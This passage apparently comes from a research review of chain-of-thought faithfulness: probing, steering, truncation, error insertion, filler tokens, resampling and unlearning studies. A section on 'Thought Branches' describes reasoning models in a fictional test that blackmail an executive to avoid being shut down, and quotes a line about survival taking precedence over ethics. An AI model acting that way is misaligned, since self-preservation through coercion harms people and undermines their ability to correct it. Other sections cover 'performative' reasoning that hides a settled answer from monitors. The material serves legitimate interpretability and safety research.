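| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | 77.8%, 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 65.4%, 89.6% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most. We would expect this if the models worked out those answers while writing.

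Being able to read an answer from the activations doesn't prove that the model has settled on it. One sentence in the anachronism task has a man speaking into his iPhone at Iwo Jima. The probe might be detecting the clash of dates, which the model has registered but not yet used. Cox and colleagues therefore tried steering, which means changing the activations while the model writes:

x̃ = x + αw

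Here x is the activation at one layer, and α sets how hard to push, towards yes if positive and towards no if negative. They added this push at every token after the prompt, on questions the model had originally answered correctly, and counted how often the answer flipped. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w.

Pushes in random directions flipped up to about half the answers, the rate that guessing would produce on a question with two possible answers. A hard enough push in any direction damages a model's ability to reason. Pushing along w flipped more answers than random pushes did for every model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, whose answers flipped least often under random pushes.

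The models often changed their reasoning to suit the new answer. On a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, a model had stated a true premise and answered correctly. When the researchers pushed it towards answering yes, it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and drew the matching conclusion, which they call confabulation. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion did not follow, which they call non-entailment. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

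Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows the models could still reason, since the invented premises fit the conclusion. They take non-entailment as a sign that steering can change the answer without acting through the written reasoning. But the most common result was incoherence, in which the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them. A language model acting as judge found 108 such cases in a random sample of 200 flipped answers, compared with 47 cases of confabulation and 40 of non-entailment. Some of the flips therefore seem to have happened because steering impaired the model's reasoning, rather than because it changed the answer the model was reasoning toward.

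The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have influenced that answer directly. The researchers acknowledge this and leave open whether steering changes an answer the model had committed to before reasoning. Stopping the steering just before the final answer would help distinguish these two possibilities. Early answers can also change during reasoning. On the anachronism questions, misleading reasoning supplied by the researchers changed more than half of each model's answers.

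### Why steering failed on a reasoning model

In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, pushing along w flipped barely more answers than random pushes did. The probe was also much worse at predicting this model's answers than those of the instruction-tuned models, except on anachronisms, where AUC still exceeded 0.9.

Cox and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model works out most of its answers while it writes, so there is little to read or steer beforehand. That doesn't explain the anachronism questions, where the answer could be read in advance but steering still failed. For those questions, they speculate that the final answer depends more on the written tokens than on the early direction, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for writing tokens that lead to correct answers. The result is encouraging for those who hope that reasoning models use their chains of thought,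 but it comes from one model, and the researchers acknowledge that their steering method may be too weak for this kind of model.

### Writing on after the answer is settled

Reasoning models can still settle on an answer early and keep writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and tried to predict each model's final choice at different points in its reasoning. They used three methods. A probe made predictions from the activations of all the tokens so far, having learned which ones to weigh most heavily. Forced answering cut the reasoning short and made the model choose immediately. A monitor, another language model, read only the text so far and named the option the text favored, if any.

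The probe had to use many tokens because the answer cannot be read from every one. On general-knowledge questions, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice 88% of the time on average. A simpler probe that read one token at a time was right 32% of the time, barely above chance.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing it. They measure this by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise as the text goes on. A difference near 0 between the two rates means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model reaches it.

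For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, which has general-knowledge questions that mostly need recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.435 and 0.227, so a good deal of its reasoning was performative even on the harder set. In smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the answer to a general-knowledge question tended to become readable later, presumably because they had less stored knowledge and needed more reasoning to reach an answer.

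In one performative case, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Before the model began to reason, the probe already assigned a probability of more than 90% to option B. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

The model did change its answer on a programming question about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% as the model reasoned about the older Python 2. At the 38th step, the model noted the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Later reasoning can therefore change a model's answer even when the model is already confident.

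To test how much the extra text contributes, Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 on the general-knowledge questions once the probe was 95% confident, and used the probe's choice as the answer. This kept 97% of the model's original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. Most of the reasoning after that point evidently made little difference to the answer.

On the general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote remarks such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" 2 times per hundred steps in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5 times per hundred in its other responses. The researchers conclude that these remarks reflect real uncertainty. The difference supports that on average, but some remarks also appeared when the answer seemed settled. The remarks also did not line up reliably with changes in the probe's confidence. They tended to follow such changes in some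 settings and precede them in others.

The gap between probe and monitor measures what the text leaves out, which doesn't establish that the reasoning has no effect. The researchers had told the monitor to name no option until the text clearly leaned towards one, so a model that was carefully checking a probable answer would also look performative. They also did not steer the models to test whether what the probe read affected the answer. GPT-OSS 20B's anachronism answers show that a probe can read an answer early even when pushing the model along that direction does not change the outcome.

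### How an early answer shapes the text

A model can lean toward an answer before it reasons without being fully settled on it. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured how this initial leaning affects the reasoning a model writes and the answer it then gives. They borrowed the term confirmation bias from psychology, where it means seeking and interpreting information in ways that support what one already believes. They used the probabilities a model gave each option when answering without reasoning as a proxy for belief, and counted the belief as stronger when the probabilities were more concentrated on one option.

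The study covered three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mainly Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. When the model began with a strong belief in one answer, its reasoning tended to be shorter, to explain that answer, and to do less to rule out the others. The reasoning also usually supported the answer the model would have given without it. If the model was confidently wrong at the start, it generally stayed wrong. This may be part of why written reasoning lowered Mistral's accuracy on the commonsense questions from 71.1% to 69.0%, while raising it from 21.7% to 34.3% on algebra problems.

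These are correlations, and a third factor could explain some of them. An easy question might produce both a confident direct answer and a short explanation, with neither affecting the other.

Wan and colleagues tested the causal effect of reasoning more directly by having a second model read the first model's reasoning just before choosing an answer. They used questions where the reasoning supported a different answer from the one the second model gave directly, and where they judged the reasoning sufficient to settle the question. On the commonsense set, OLMo2-7B followed Mistral's reasoning 78% of the time when its own prior belief was weak, but only 50% when it was strong. Mistral followed OLMo2's reasoning 83% of the time when its belief was weak and 51% when it was strong. With a strong prior belief, each model therefore went against reasoning judged sufficient about half the time.

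## Whether the answer changes when the steps are cut, corrupted or reworded

Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning, without looking at its activations, by changing the text and checking whether the model then gives a different answer. Lanham and colleagues devised four such tests in 2023, and later researchers have reused or adapted all of them. Each test can only provide evidence against one particular way of being unfaithful, so none of them can show that a chain of thought is faithful.

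### Four changes to the text

To test early answering, the researchers cut the reasoning short and asked the model for an answer. They gave it none of the reasoning, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. If the model gives its eventual answer however little of the reasoning it has, the reasoning may be post-hoc. If the answer keeps changing as sentences are added, the model probably had not settled on it at the start.

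Adding mistakes also tests for post-hoc reasoning. A second model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continues from there and answers. On the Huhulian question, the error changed 24% to 20%. The original model then calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%, which was not one of the choices, and picked C, 4.67%, instead of D.

Lanham and colleagues report that the model often picks the nearest option when its result is not listed, and they give this case as an example. But 6% is slightly closer to 7.2% than to 4.67%. If the model had picked the nearest option, it would have answered D again, and the test would have recorded no effect even though the model had carried the error through its whole calculation.

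Paraphrasing tests whether the wording of the reasoning carries information that human readers can't see. A model might use words or punctuation that help it reach the answer but mean nothing to anyone else. In the test, a second model rewords only the opening sentences, because the last ones nearly always state the answer. The original model then writes the rest. The second model isn't given the question, so it can't work out the answer and add it to the text. If hidden information were behind the benefit of written reasoning, rewording should lower accuracy.

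The filler-token test replaces all of the reasoning with dots. The model could use the extra forward passes for calculations that its text doesn't describe. If dots alone raised accuracy, the benefit of a chain of thought might come from the extra passes rather than the words.

### The area over the curve

Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on eight multiple-choice benchmarks with their 175-billion-parameter assistant. The model wrote 100 samples of reasoning for each question, with an average length of four sentences. To summarise early answering in one number, they plotted how often the shortened text led to the same answer as the full text, and measured the area above that curve:

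AOC = 1 − ∫₀¹ m(f) df

Here f is the fraction of the reasoning given to the model, and m(f) is the share of samples in which the model gives the same answer as it does with the full reasoning. A higher score means that the answer depended more on the written reasoning.

Suppose that some four-sentence chains gave these results (the numbers are invented):

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
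| Same answer as with the full text | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

If straight lines join the points, the average heights of the four segments are 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. Each segment is a quarter of the width, so the area under the curve is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95) = 0.70, and the area above it is 0.30. Lanham and colleagues calculated a score for each length of reasoning, then averaged the scores, weighting each by how common that length was. If 60% of a benchmark's samples had four sentences and scored 0.30, and the rest had five and scored 0.20, the benchmark's score would be 0.26.

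A model that gives the same answer regardless of the text scores 0, but no model can be expected to score 1, because some answers match by chance. If a model guessed at random among five options until it had the fourth sentence, its answers would match 20% of the time at each of the first four points, giving a score of 0.70.

### Results from 2023

| Benchmark | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes | Change in accuracy from written reasoning (points) |
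|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

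Written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets of school science questions. The two tests rank the benchmarks in almost the same order, which is some evidence that they measure the same thing.

The scores were only weakly related to how much written reasoning improved accuracy. Written reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point, yet LogiQA had the second-highest score. It lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, but the model still relied on its reasoning more there than it did on four benchmarks where reasoning helped. Text that influences an answer can make it worse as well as better. Lanham and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought may be faithful even when it doesn't improve performance.

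In the other two tests, dots never raised accuracy and slightly lowered it on two benchmarks, and reworded reasoning led to nearly the same accuracy as the original on almost every benchmark. For this model, neither extra passes nor a code hidden in the wording seemed to explain the gains from written reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. To save computing time, they measured only how often a model gives the same answer with and without any reasoning. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers stayed the same more often as models grew and as the sums got easier. The researchers suggested that people who need faithful explanations might do better with a less capable model.

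### Reliance or accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, dispute what this comparison of sizes measured. A weak model may give the same answer twice because it favours a particular letter, whatever the question. They therefore divided the original measure by a measure of that habit:

normalised score = S / N

S is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. N is the share on which the model, answering without reasoning, picks the same letter before and after the options are shuffled.

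A weak model that always answers A has an S and N of 100%, so its normalised score is 1. A strong model might keep its answer on 90% of questions (S) but pick the same letter only 30% of the time when the options are reordered (N), because it follows the right answer to its new letter. Its score would be 3. The weak model therefore relies on its reasoning less than the strong one by the raw measure, but more by the normalised measure.

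The researchers tried both measures on three families of open models. In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the raw measure showed the most reliance on reasoning at 1 billion and less in smaller and larger models. Lanham and colleagues had found a similar pattern with the peak at 13 billion. Normalising mostly flattened the Pythia curve, since the smallest models had mainly been repeating the same answer letters. Among the Llama 2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion), larger models kept their answers more often by either measure. The finding that larger models rely less on their written reasoning therefore replicated, but the idea that 13 billion parameters is a special size did not.

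Across all the models and benchmarks, the raw measure had almost no linear relationship with accuracy (R² = 0.025), while the normalised one had a strong one (R² = 0.74). Bentham and colleagues therefore warn against using either to measure faithfulness, because a score that mostly follows accuracy is little evidence about reasoning. But part of the correlation comes from how the normalised score is calculated. When the options are shuffled, an accurate model picks the right option under its new letter, which lowers N and so raises the normalised score.

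A simpler problem with the comparison is that a model that reaches D both with and without written steps may still use them when they are there. It could reach D by a rough estimate without the steps and by the written multiplication with them. Adding mistakes to the steps is less open to this objection, because the corrupted text leads towards a different answer, but Lanham and colleagues did not run that test across model sizes.

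### Cutting the reasoning of newer models

Reasoning models write far more than the few sentences that Lanham and colleagues cut. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) took reasoning that averaged 2,391 tokens per problem, kept the first 75%, 50% or 25%, and added a cue such as "Wait, I have enough information to get the final answer." With 75% of the text, accuracy hardly fell. With 25%, the models still solved nearly half of the problems they had originally solved. Some wrong answers also became right, so the later text had sometimes led the models to wrong answers.

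A quarter of this text's 2,391 tokens is about 600, several times the length of the reasoning Lanham and colleagues studied. A model can work out its answer in that space and use the rest to check it. The last three quarters may then be unnecessary for the answer, and so count as post-hoc in an early-answering test, even though the first quarter produced the answer.

The start of the curve shows whether the model could give its final answer before writing any reasoning. Boppana and colleagues measured this with forced answering, another name for the early-answering test. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B often gave their final answers from the beginning on general-knowledge questions, but began near chance on graduate-level science. This is the same contrast as between AQuA and the school science questions, but in much stronger models and on harder questions.

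*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests methods for ending a model's reasoning early to save computation. It found that correctness generally rises with more reasoning, though not steadily. For most of the methods, the most common failure on GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3.5-4B was stopping too soon. In most of those cases, the correct result first appeared in the text near the point where the method had stopped. We would expect this if the models were still working out their answers.

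Training a model to reason does not guarantee that it will rely on the text. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, refined early answering by cutting after every token and comparing probabilities instead of chosen answers:

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k of T reasoning tokens, p_T is its probability after all of them, and JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the two differ. A score near 0 means the answer was about as likely at the start as at the end.

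The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model, by reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding correct answers. On 18 of the 40, the model finished training with a score below 0.1, and they conclude that it had effectively decided on those answers before reasoning. They also trained the model to answer directly. On the puzzles where its reasoning had mattered least, direct answering worked about as well or better, which supports their conclusion. But the model is small, and it could learn these puzzles without reasoning, so the result may not apply to hard problems.

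### Dots and rewording in newer models

The finding that dots don't help no longer holds. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), DeepSeek V3 scored 54% on an addition task involving one fact when it answered immediately, and about 72% with 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer. With two facts, 50 dots raised its score only from 21.1% to 24.1%. The filler did not help when it came before the question. That fits the idea that the model uses the extra passes to work on the problem, since it can't start before it has read it. Neither DeepSeek V3 nor Kimi K2, which also improved, had been through reinforcement learning to reason at length. (Researchers can also train models specifically to use filler.)

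The effect varies with the task and the type of filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that every type of filler helped Qwen3-235B-Instruct on a task of counting variables, and that none helped on an arithmetic task. In four-digit multiplication, numbers from the Fibonacci sequence raised accuracy by 1.5%, while the names of animals or fruits reduced it to nearly zero. Lanham and colleagues tried only dots, and a failure with one kind of filler does not show that a model can't compute without writing its steps. The successes show that a model can do useful computation while writing meaningless text, but not how much unstated computation it does while writing an ordinary chain of thought, which still raises accuracy more than filler does.

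Rewording also affects reasoning models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of change to the reasoning of nine open models, using problems that all nine could solve. Having another model paraphrase everything written so far lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including those that inserted errors. When the paraphrase came early, it shortened the reasoning of several models by about 60%, although it replaced only the first few steps.

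The paraphrases kept the content but removed remarks such as "wait" and "let me check". In unedited reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. After a paraphrase, the models continued in its more confident style, and about 8% of their sentences expressed doubt. The wording mattered because ordinary expressions of doubt seem to make a model check its work, not because it contained hidden information. A fall in accuracy after paraphrasing is therefore not enough to show that a model hides information in its wording.

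### Models that repair the error

Von Recum and colleagues also tried inserting a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters, a passage from Wikipedia, or the start of an unrelated piece of reasoning. They made each change at five points in the text and had the model continue eight times. In most cases, the model still answered nearly every problem correctly in at least five of the eight attempts.

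In one problem, the model had to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is placed in front of it. The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the wording of the problem and continued correctly.

The adding-mistakes test would count this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning because the final answer did not change. But the model had responded to the error, which suggests it was not ignoring its text. The area over the curve can't distinguish a model that ignores its written reasoning from one that reads it carefully enough to find the mistake. The problem gets worse as models improve. When QwQ-32B took over edited reasoning that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had begun, it recovered on 97% of problems. When the small model took over from QwQ-32B, it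 recovered on 67%, about the same as with its own text. The score therefore depends heavily on a model's skill at correcting errors.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, separate the possible responses. They altered one step, cut off everything after it, had the model continue, and used a language model to sort the results. These are their figures for grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and for a collection of harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard):

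| Model | Benchmark | Ignored the error silently | Corrected it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | BIG-Bench Hard | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | GSM8K | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

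The first two models are instruction-tuned, and the third learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The third model followed errors much less often on the harder tasks and openly corrected more of them. An older test that recorded only the final answer would have made it seem less reliant on its reasoning.

The judging model did not reliably separate ignoring an error from correcting it. When Jia and Mu changed its instructions, the share of Gemma's recoveries that it labelled as silent ranged from 4% to 89%. Human annotators thought that, under the original instructions, it had counted too many open corrections. The last column, which covers whether the model followed the error, is more reliable. Two annotators agreed with each other in every case, and their verdicts matched the published labels 96% of the time.

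Task difficulty made the largest difference. When Jia and Mu altered a number in Gemma's reasoning, the model followed the error 3.9% of the time on word problems and 64.5% of the time on long arithmetic expressions. They conclude that written reasoning begins to determine the answer as a model nears the limit of its ability. Lanham and colleagues had suggested the same explanation for results on AQuA and LogiQA.

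The low figure for word problems seems to conflict with Bao and colleagues' finding that random digits in GPT-3.5's working ruined its answers to such problems. But they replaced all the numbers, whereas Jia and Mu changed one step and let the model continue, so it could easily recover with the question and the other steps intact. Recovery is harder when the error comes at the very end. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models often copied a plausible but wrong final value that the researchers had inserted into the models' reasoning.

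Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, included the distinction in their definition of faithfulness. They inserted a step that restated a question's options wrongly, for example by moving each option to the next letter. A model passed if it pointed out the error and kept its conclusion, or if it accepted the error and changed its conclusion to match. It failed if it did neither, for instance by ignoring the step.

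The six reasoning models passed between 46% and 58% of the time on graduate-level science questions, and between 49% and 68% on general-knowledge ones. They usually did better when the inserted step was phrased as a second thought. For example, QwQ-32B's pass rate for shifted letters on the science questions rose from 40% to 69%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models sometimes overlook a step that reads like a routine continuation. These failures are not clear evidence of post-hoc reasoning, because the correct list of options was still in the prompt, and a model that used that list instead of the faulty copy could have relied on all its other steps.

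### Text the model would not have written

All of these tests put the model in a situation that its own writing would rarely produce. Jia and Mu accept that no model would write some of their inserted sentences on its own, such as one that abruptly declares a wrong option clearly correct. They reply that the edits were not just noise, since words from an inserted error appeared more often in continuations that went wrong. They also point out that models increasingly work with text from elsewhere, such as search results and the output of other models. The tests are therefore a good way to study what happens when someone tampers with a model's reasoning, but they don't show that untouched reasoning works the same way.

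Cutting the text has a similar problem, because a model rarely has to answer in the middle of a thought. Boppana and colleagues found that smaller models' forced answers lagged further behind what a probe could read from their activations, and suggested that the unfamiliar prompt may be the cause. If so, the test would make a model look more dependent on its remaining reasoning than it is. Long rows of dots are also unlike most training text. Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole chain of thought with a single "...", citing their earlier finding that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements. Du and colleagues used restarts, which avoid inserting outside text but are better suited to testing individual steps.

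An edit also changes how much information the text contains. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added one sentence that gave away the answer at different places in otherwise unchanged reasoning. Depending on where the sentence was, the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 and the adding-mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54. They propose instead shuffling the steps, which keeps the content of each one, and measuring how much less likely the original answer becomes. That score ranged only from 0.07 to 0.12. But its highest value was still 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 2.7 times for early answering and 1.5 times for adding mistakes, so its advantage is less clear than the raw ranges suggest. Shuffled steps are also unlike what a model would normally write.

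Their stronger evidence comes from training copies of Gemma 3 4B with rewards for correct answers and, in some copies, for a high score on one of the tests. With the early-answering reward, the reasoning averaged 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 when only correctness was rewarded, and 27% of the texts explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% with the shuffling reward. The adding-mistakes reward made the model correct itself less often, so inserted errors changed its answers more often and its score rose. A model can therefore score higher on the early-answering or adding-mistakes test while its reasoning becomes less informative or less careful.

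## Which individual steps affect the answer

Process supervision grades individual steps, so its value depends partly on what each step contributes. An answer can depend on the written reasoning as a whole even when most of its sentences make no difference. Researchers can test one sentence by altering it, but the model may detect that the new text isn't its own and correct it. Other tests avoid this problem by having the model rewrite its own reasoning, or by changing the model instead of the text.

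### Restarting the model from a chosen sentence

Resampling means having the model regenerate the rest of its reasoning many times from a chosen point. Because each token is drawn at random, the continuations differ and may reach different answers. To test a sentence's effect, researchers resample from just before and just after it, then compare the two sets of final answers. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used 100 continuations from each point.

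Suppose the model has restated the Huhulian question and next writes "I need 24% of 30%". Suppose also that 90 of 100 continuations from after this sentence end in D, compared with 78 of 100 from just before it (these counts are invented). The 12-point gap understates the sentence's effect, because a model restarted before the sentence often writes the same thing again. If 60 of the second hundred began with a sentence of the same meaning, and 54 of those ended in D, then only 24 of the 40 that began differently (60%) ended in D. It is better to compare the 90% with this 60%, which excludes the continuations that repeated the sentence.

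Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the restarts whose new sentence differed in meaning from the original, according to an automatic measure of similarity. They scored the sentence by how far the two distributions of answers diverge:

importance = Σₐ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a when the model writes a different sentence, and q(a) is the share when it keeps the original. If all answers other than D are grouped together, the example gives 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31. Without the filter, the score would be 0.06.

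This comparison uses only text that the model generated, at points where it might have generated that text anyway. This avoids planting errors that the model could detect or forcing it to answer partway through its reasoning. The drawback is the amount of computation required. Responses in the study averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in a response of that length would take more than 14,000 continuations.

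### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They chose ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. They used GPT-4o to sort the sentences by function. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty, including decisions to backtrack, had the largest average effect on the final answer. Calculations and recalled facts had smaller effects, though they made up over half of the text.

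Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence gave a different ranking, with calculations at the top, because a forced answer shifts once the model has written down a result. But restarting just before a calculation changes little if an earlier sentence has already set it up, since the model will nearly always carry it out anyway.

In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. Forced answering did not reveal the importance of this sentence, because the model had not yet started converting.

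The researchers also found that some of the model's attention heads focus on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Sentences that drew more of this attention tended to have more effect on later text, but the correlation was weak (0.22), and a sentence's position in the response may explain part of it.

The ranking comes from just twenty responses from one model, and later work only partly confirms it. Du and colleagues studied correct responses from Qwen3-1.7B and found that expressions of uncertainty were among the steps most likely to affect the answer, whether or not the model's thinking mode was on. But with thinking mode on, calculations also ranked near the top.

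A step can score low under resampling even if the model needs it. Du and colleagues give the example of a model working through a logical expression that it always evaluates correctly. Each intermediate result may be necessary, but restarting the reasoning before any of them leads to the same answer, because the model writes the result again. Resampling measures how much the answer depends on the model writing a particular sentence rather than whatever else it would have written there.

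### Ideas that return after removal

A model can also leave out an idea at one point and write it a few sentences later. To account for this, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resampled repeatedly and counted how many rounds it took until the idea stopped reappearing. They then measured the idea's effect using only continuations in which it never reappeared.

They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. They took 20 responses that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Some contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These sentences were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed how often the models blackmailed him. Sentences that set out a plan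 had more effect. Ordinary resampling had shown roughly equal effects for every kind of sentence.

Someone reading these responses for a motive would probably pick out the statements about survival. Macar and colleagues think these statements may be rationalisations. But they do not rule out self-preservation as a cause, because a model could represent that aim in its activations without writing it down.

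They also compared resampled sentences with handwritten ones. Inserting handwritten doubts or ethical concerns into the reasoning barely changed blackmail rates. When they instead chose sentences with similar meanings from the model's own continuations at that point, some kinds of sentence eliminated blackmail. The contrast was less clear in mathematics, where handwritten sentences failed to affect the text immediately after them in 9% of cases, compared with 32% for resampled ones. The case against handwritten edits is therefore stronger for decisions like whether to blackmail than for mathematics.

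### Removing a step's content from the weights

A fact removed from the written reasoning may still be stored in the model's weights. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore removed the content of a step from the weights. They took one sentence of the model's reasoning and trained the model to make that sentence's content words less likely, changing only a part of each layer that is thought to store facts. They then asked the altered model the same question and had it answer directly, without writing any reasoning. They counted the chain of thought as faithful if unlearning at least one of its sentences changed the answer.

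The study tested four instruction-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only questions that a model answered the same way with and without reasoning. In this table, the first figure in each pair is the share of answers that changed after unlearning. The second is the share that changed when another model added a mistake to the text.

| Model | ARC Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
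|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40%, 16% | 44%, 18% | 29%, 30% | 31%, 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64%, 31% | 69%, 46% | 65%, 65% | 71%, 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 40%, 32% | 60%, 36% | 45%, 37% | 48%, 30% |
| Phi-3 mini | 39%, 28% | 46%, 38% | 54%, 52% | 22%, 50% |

Unlearning changed more answers in 12 of the 16 comparisons. It changed 39% to 69% of answers on the school science questions in ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA, where cutting the text had barely affected Lanham and colleagues' model. When the altered models wrote out their reasoning again, it usually supported a different answer too.

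Some of these changes may come from accidental damage to the model. The researchers checked each altered model on 20 other questions from the same dataset, and between 0.5% and 5.2% of those answers changed. A chain had about five steps, and the answer could change at any of them. If the damage from each step were independent, damage alone could change about 23% of answers in the worst case, Mistral on sports, compared with the 45% observed. For Phi-3 on ARC Challenge, it would account for only 2.5% out of 39%. Damage is therefore unlikely to explain the overall result, but it makes some of the figures hard to compare.

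An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another way to reach the same answer, or the step may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness.

The test shows that a written step states knowledge the answer depends on. It cannot show that writing the step helped produce the answer, because the altered model answers without writing any steps. Post-hoc reasoning can therefore pass the test if it accurately states the facts behind an answer the model had already reached.

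The method suits factual questions better than calculations. Sun and colleagues point out that numbers and operators appear in all kinds of problems. Suppressing them therefore does not reliably erase what is specific to one step, and it may disrupt unrelated calculations.

### Steps and self-checks with almost no effect

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, looked for steps in mathematical reasoning that have almost no effect, which they call decorative. They made small random changes to the numbers in a step, cut the reasoning off there and had the model answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well:

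score = ½ ( |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| )

Δ₁ is the resulting change in the probability of the original answer when the earlier steps are intact, and Δ₂ is the change when they are altered. Measuring Δ₂ can identify a step that looks unnecessary only because earlier steps contain the same information. Steps that scored 0.005 or less counted as decorative.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion. Decorative and influential steps were mixed throughout the text, though later steps tended to score higher.

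Some of the decorative steps were self-checks. In one kind of test, the researchers altered the numbers in the earlier steps but left a correct check in place. The model sometimes followed the check and recovered the right answer, and sometimes ignored it and gave a wrong answer based on the altered numbers. When the researchers steered the model's activations during an ignored check, the model used the check and answered correctly in up to about 51% of these cases, so it could often have used the checks it ignored.

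Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps largely preserved Nemotron 3 Super's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The researchers also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of its own solutions, shortened in this way. Its average reasoning on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 66% is about the share that remained.)

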